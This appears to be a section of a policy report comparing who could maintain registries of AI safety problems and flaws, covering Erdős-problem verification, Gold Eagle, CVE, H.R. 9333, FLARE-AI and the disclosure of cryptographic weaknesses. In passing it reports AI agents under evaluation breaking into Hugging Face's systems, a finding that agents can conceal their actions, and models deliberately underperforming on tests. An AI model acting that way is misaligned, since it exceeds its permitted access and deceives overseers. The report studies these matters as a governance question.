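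In 2025, a steward who let the AI confirm its own answers would have added many errors to the list. Feng and colleagues ran an agent on 700 open problems. Its built-in checker passed 212 answers as potentially correct, but only 13 of them correctly answered the intended question. Some of the misreadings could have been avoided by giving the agent the definitions on Bloom's website. Others came from copying errors on the site or from Erdős's own papers. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell as they and outside experts found earlier work.

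Models and the methods for checking them have improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a set of 68 especially difficult conjectures that Bloom chose from the problems still open in August 2026. By 29 October, 17 had been solved. Epoch AI states each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and its software accepts a model's proof only if it proves exactly that statement. When a problem had no Lean version, Epoch AI used software to translate it and Bloom reviewed the translation. So he had to check each statement once instead of reading every submitted proof.

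Checking solutions with Lean has spread quickly. The share of resolved problems on Bloom's list with a recorded Lean solution rose from less than 1% in September 2025 to 54% in October 2026. But Epoch AI still updates its list of solved problems by hand, and cautions that the list may not include every solution.

The rest of the checking has not kept up. In an undated post, Tao described an "unprecedented backlog" of nearly 20 claimed solutions awaiting assessment, up from one or two at a time. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read. Tao has since stepped away from the site's community to do other work, and Noga Alon, who solved dozens of the problems, has stopped trying to solve more because AI can do it. Bloom's list could therefore lose expert volunteers when it needs more of them.

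On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%, so a steward could not mark all 372 as solved. Complete Lean proofs came with 42%. Four days after the release, nobody had compared the Lean statements with the original problems, the step at which many of the 2025 agent's answers had failed. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

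The release included solutions to many of Epoch AI's 68 conjectures, but the Erdős database recorded no newly resolved problems between 1 and 17 October. Volunteers may have been waiting for the solutions to be checked rather than struggling with the workload. Either way, anyone who read the list in those weeks would have seen solved problems marked as open.

People who maintain lists of AI safety problems could automate the search for new papers more easily than the checking of whether a problem is solved. A model that searched every month might well have found the fifth method in Marlow's invented entry and the two teams that reproduced it. But no proof checker could have decided whether success on withdrawn models was enough to close the entry.

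### Gold Eagle and the growing number of entries

The US government is trying automation on a much larger scale. On 14 July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI-backed clearing house for software flaws. It is meant to speed up the discovery, ranking and repair of flaws that AI finds, according to *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026). *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a tool that CISA and the Treasury introduced in August to spot duplicate reports and help validate them.

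Removing duplicates is a sensible job for software, because many people now run similar models on the same programs and are likely to find the same flaws. A missed duplicate only wastes some of an analyst's time, but if the tool merges two separate flaws, a hospital may repair one and believe it has repaired both. A person should therefore confirm the merges, which uses up part of the time saved.

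SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs. It also noted that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. Hsiao's *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (2026) reported that analysts had already begun to ask whether the initiative could get flaws repaired as well as found.

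Experts who spoke to Geller in August, when the program was about a month old, thought the government's promises were overblown but said the program could help organisations decide which flaws to deal with first. The useful test will be how many duplicates the tool catches, how many separate flaws it wrongly merges, and how long it takes to repair a flaw after a valid report.

Some specialists want to change the system as well as automate parts of it. In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* that AI-driven threats were outpacing the usual ways of managing flaws, and proposed four structural changes to rebuild the system around CVE.

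Faster tools may not reduce a steward's total workload, because AI also adds entries. Suppose analysts spent an hour on each of the roughly 48,000 CVE entries published in 2025, and new software then halved the time per entry. The 100,000 or so entries published in 2026 by mid-November would still have taken them about 50,000 hours, slightly more than in all of 2025, and NIST would still have had its backlog to clear. AI did not cause all of the growth in entries.

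Lists of AI safety problems receive far fewer new entries than CVE, so their maintainers' work would come mainly from judging papers that claim to answer the questions already listed. There will be more of these papers as models write more research. If a list gets ten a year and an expert needs a day to judge each one, a volunteer can manage. At 200 a year, judging them would take most of a full-time job, even if software found and summarised every paper.

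## Who should do the upkeep: the proposals compared

Even with good software, a steward needs someone who knows enough to decide whether an entry should change. People who work on AI have proposed, and in some cases built, six kinds of organisation that could employ or recruit that person: a national agency, an international body, an independent non-profit, a university group, a consortium of AI companies, and a federation in which many bodies add entries under common rules. Most of the proposals concern incidents and flaws, so applying them to lists of open research problems takes some guesswork.

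### A national agency

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wants the US government to run a national database of AI incidents. Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs its US work, would require companies to report the most serious events, such as deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but would let them choose whether to report near misses. She argues that companies could trace the root cause of a failure more easily if they could compare similar incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists the Center for Data Innovation, the Federation of American Scientists and a Stanford University institute among the other supporters.

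Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objected that a sweeping requirement would burden developers and collect information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities, which is close to Jeanmarie's compulsory category. They disagree more about lawsuits, which Thierer thinks reporting could invite. Jeanmarie says a company could defend itself in court by showing that it had joined a monitoring scheme and acted on what it learned. Her argument works for a company that repaired the fault, but if a company reported a fault and did nothing, the report would be proof that it knew. A voluntary database would therefore probably miss the companies with the most to hide.

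McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, also wants governments to collect this information. In June 2026 he advised them to start with security incidents, where they already have procedures and face less political resistance, and to widen the collection once they have the capacity. He also asked them to label the data as security data, because security and general safety specialists use different methods and neither group's rules suit the other's cases. This is a realistic start, but such a database would leave out many harms for years, and a government that lost interest might never add them.

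A bill in the U.S. House, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333, 2026), would take a similar route by setting up a voluntary program at NIST for reporting AI flaws. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week after three members proposed it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a separate bill that would make reports of serious incidents compulsory.

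The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) contains the fullest version of the voluntary plan. NIST would bring companies, academics and civil society groups together to define nine terms, including "hazard", "misuse" and "catastrophe". It would also set up a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. NIST could maintain the database itself or choose a university, a research institution or a group of them to do so. This flexibility would make it easier to replace a maintainer that neglected the database.

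But the text provides no money for the database and sets no schedule for rechecking entries. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, so an unanswered research question would not qualify.

NIST has a backlog in its National Vulnerability Database, and software flaws are easier to define than AI flaws, so there is reason for caution about giving it this work too. Its funding is also uncertain. Congress gave NIST's AI centre up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, but he called that "insufficient". He proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

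Priorities can change with the government too. The centre was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under President Trump, and would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation under Obernolte's bill. The bill would at least establish the centre in law, so abolishing it would take another vote in Congress.

### An international body

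An international steward would depend less on any one government's priorities. The best existing model is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise them, and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind reviewed a draft. The writers still had full discretion over the content. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

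The International AI Safety Report (2025) has a recurring mandate, so governments expect a new edition and would notice if none appeared. Its team said in a press release that the field was evolving too quickly for one edition a year, and that it had introduced shorter "Key Updates" on critical developments. It published one in October 2025 and another in November.

The report is a survey, though, and has no separate entries that someone could mark as solved. Its scope can also change between editions. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced AI. The steward of a registry could not drop a subject as easily, because they would have to retire its entries or find someone else to take them over.

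The United Nations also has a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the panel's first single-topic brief, on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. The panel released the brief unedited in September, in time for a meeting of world leaders. This shows that an international body can work quickly on one urgent subject, but not that it could keep hundreds of entries current.

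Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. These ties do not show that the panel softened its findings, and its brief was critical. The panel found that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions. But readers need to know about the ties to judge future work. Yoshua Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so neither body is a fully independent check on the other.

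### A non-profit or a university group

An independent non-profit can list failures that would embarrass a company or a government. The Responsible AI Collaborative does this with the AI Incident Database, and the proposed CVE Foundation would have done the same for software flaws. The usual objection is lack of money, and the Incident Database has had to appeal for funds to cover its upkeep. A non-profit also has no power to make companies share what they know.

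A university group, such as the one behind MIT's risk repository, has similar freedom and easier access to the specialists who can judge research problems. But short contracts and grants make it fragile, as they did with many of the biological databases.

One remedy is to give a permanent institution charge of the site and let academics edit the entries in their own subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works this way and has an endowment. A yearly check of Anwar and colleagues' 200-odd questions might cost $40,000, which would require an endowment of about $1 million if it paid out 4% a year. A $100,000 grant like the AI Incident Database's, invested at the same rate, would produce only $4,000 a year. Few funders are likely to commit $1 million to a list before its steward has shown that people use it, so a new registry would probably need ordinary grants for its first few years.

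### A consortium of AI companies

AI companies are often the first to learn how their systems fail, and they employ many of the people who could judge whether a problem is solved. McGregor thinks they are in many ways the best placed to catalogue incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could take this on. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another, but outsiders cannot see what they exchange.

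*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers publish the flaw reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a flaw could plausibly affect the competitors' models too. Private exchanges would leave few public traces, so the Forum's members may share more than this suggests. Even if they do, university researchers and small companies outside the Forum would not benefit.

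McGregor's advice to companies would make their products safer but add little to a public registry. He recommends that they collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's legal liability. He is working with an organisation called Arcadia Impact on how to do this.

Suppose an AI assistant sends a customer's medical file to the wrong person. The company's lawyers might tell its engineers that the assistant must confirm the recipient before sending any file. The company fixes the fault, but a rival with the same fault learns nothing. A consortium could circulate the requirement among its members without describing the incident. This would help the rival and reveal less to anyone planning a lawsuit.

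The consortium's independence would be a bigger difficulty. A company about to release a model has a reason to want a safety problem marked as solved, and so do its competitors if they plan similar releases. The members could pay for outside editors and agree not to overrule them. This would work only if the members could not cut the budget after a decision they disliked, so the editors would again need an endowment or a long contract.

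### A federation under common rules

A federation divides the work among many organisations, as CVE does with its numbering authorities. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, is a step towards the same arrangement for AI flaws. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems' forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Someone who found a flaw that affected several companies' models often had to fill in a separate form for each company.

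FLARE-AI replaces these forms with a single one:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the reporter gets guidance on which authorities to contact, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
2. The reporter fills in six required fields and, if they wish, others that apply to the case, up to 30 in all.
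3. The software produces a report in a format that other programs can read, and suggests who should receive it.
4. The reporter can then send the report to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

The FLARE-AI paper's co-authors include McGregor and people from Google, MIT's risk project, the organisation that runs AVID, and CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to FLARE-AI. H.R. 9333 defines a flaw in almost the same words as Longpre and colleagues, so a national database could probably accept FLARE-AI reports with few changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

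FLARE-AI helps find candidates, but most upkeep comes after a report arrives. If a reporter sends one flaw to five databases, five editors have to decide whether it fits their rules. A year later, one may mark the flaw as fixed while the other four still list it as active. To prevent this, the databases would need a shared identifier and a rule about whose decision on status counts. CVE has both, but it relies on a central service with a single funder.

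For research problems, members could divide the list by subject. If ten university groups each looked after 20 of 200 questions and one group stopped, 180 questions would still have a steward, and the other nine groups could divide up its 20. Somebody would still need to notice that the group had stopped.

### What the law already requires

Lawmakers have already given AI companies and some public bodies duties to report or review.

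| Law or code | What companies must report | What someone must review | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Large developers review their safety frameworks every year | The frameworks and, from 2027, a yearly anonymised summary of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Large developers review their safety frameworks every year | The frameworks |
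| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The European Commission considers every year whether to change its lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses | A database of high-risk AI systems, with exceptions |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies choose whether to sign | Serious incidents | Signatories with the most capable models reassess their safety frameworks every year | Summaries of the frameworks, where needed to manage a risk |

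A safety framework is a company's account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Neither these laws nor the code requires anyone to publish a list of unsolved safety problems. A framework may mention a risk that the company cannot yet test for, but it covers only that company's models, so a reader would have to compare several frameworks to find the gaps they share.

The incident reports go to public authorities, and California exempts them from its public records law, so the steward of a public registry could not rely on requesting copies. McGregor points out that the reporting duties in California and the EU also cover only the most serious cases, and that nobody yet has the systems to collect and distribute such data on a large scale.

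The EU's yearly review of its own lists is the closest of these duties to registry upkeep, because the law names who must reconsider the lists and how often. Legislators could similarly require a named body to recheck a public list of open problems every year. They would also have to fund the work, since NIST's experience suggests that a duty without enough staff leads to a backlog.

### Entries that might help attackers

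Some entries could do harm if everyone could read them, whoever the steward is. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government. The companies made public only part of what a registry entry would normally contain.

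| Information | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|
| What is affected | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet", but not NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers |
| Urgency | No immediate threat to the public |
| What defenders should do | Move to post-quantum cryptography sooner; the two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 |
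| How the attacks work | Withheld |
| When the researchers found them | "In recent months"; exact dates withheld |
| When the companies will publish more | Not stated |

Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. A registry could follow the rule these cases suggest and publish details unless they would help someone attack a system that people rely on.

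The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agrees that researchers should be careful about disclosing such discoveries, especially when defenders need time to respond. But her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) distinguishes this caution from slowing research. She argues that confidence in cryptography comes from open scrutiny, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her point about rediscovery doesn't depend on that commercial interest. If the two companies found the same weaknesses, which is unclear from their statement, a third group could probably find them too.

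Keeping an attack method secret is less useful if attackers are likely to rediscover it. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its encryption. If the method stays secret for two years, the hospital finishes in time. If attackers rediscover it after six months, the hospital is exposed for a year, and for longer if nobody told it to start. A steward who withholds the method should therefore still publish the warning and the remedy. The steward could also reserve a code for the entry before publishing any details, as CVE does, so that everyone could refer to it in the meantime.

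Most open research problems need no such treatment. An attacker gains little from learning that nobody can reliably tell when a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. Evaluation gaps are less clear-cut. Röttger and colleagues found that most safety data sets were only in English. Publishing this could encourage an attacker to try other languages, but the attacker could easily have thought of that anyway, and the researchers who might fill the gap need to know about it.

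Secrecy also makes upkeep harder. Outside researchers cannot help solve a problem they don't know about, and readers cannot notice when a hidden entry is outdated. Each restricted entry therefore needs a date on which someone must decide again whether to publish it. The steward also needs secure storage, since Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. A government agency is better equipped for this than most university groups, but it may not share findings with other countries. Anthropic and OpenAI mention reporting their discoveries only to the US government.

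### Ratings for each candidate

In the table, ratings marked (E) rest mainly on evidence from an existing registry or a similar body, and those marked (A) rest mainly on argument. All the ratings are judgements, and some marked (E) depend on a single case.

| Steward | Independence | Stable funding | Expertise | Access to unpublished findings | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | Medium (A) | Medium (E) | Medium (E) | High (E) | Low (E) |
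| International body | Medium (E) | Medium (A) | High (E) | Low (A) | Medium (A) |
| Independent non-profit | High (A) | Low (E) | Medium (E) | Low (E) | Medium (A) |
| University group | High (A) | Low (E) | High (A) | Low (A) | Medium (A) |
| Company consortium | Low (A) | High (A) | High (A) | High (A) | Low (A) |
| Federation | Medium (A) | Medium (E) | Medium (E) | Medium (E) | Medium (E) |

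The national agency gets "medium" for funding because the US government has kept CVE going but left the National Vulnerability Database short of staff. It gets "low" for ease of replacement because neither of those registries had a ready substitute. It gets "high" for access because, in the cryptography case, two companies gave the government findings that they kept from everyone else.

Parts of a federation are easier to replace. CVE's numbering authorities could carry on without any one member, but not without the central service. The federation is rated "medium" for access because software suppliers routinely number their own flaws, while AI developers seem to share few reports with rivals. Every rating for the company consortium rests on argument, because the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges are private. The Forum's members could easily afford the work, but they might not keep paying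 for it.

How much each column matters depends on the list. For a registry of attacks or incidents, access to unpublished findings is very important, which favours an agency, a consortium or a federation that includes companies. For a list of open research problems, most of the evidence is in published papers, so access matters less than expertise and steady funding. Independence also matters more for a list of this kind, because an editor has to decide whether a claimed solution is good enough, and companies may have products that depend on the answer.
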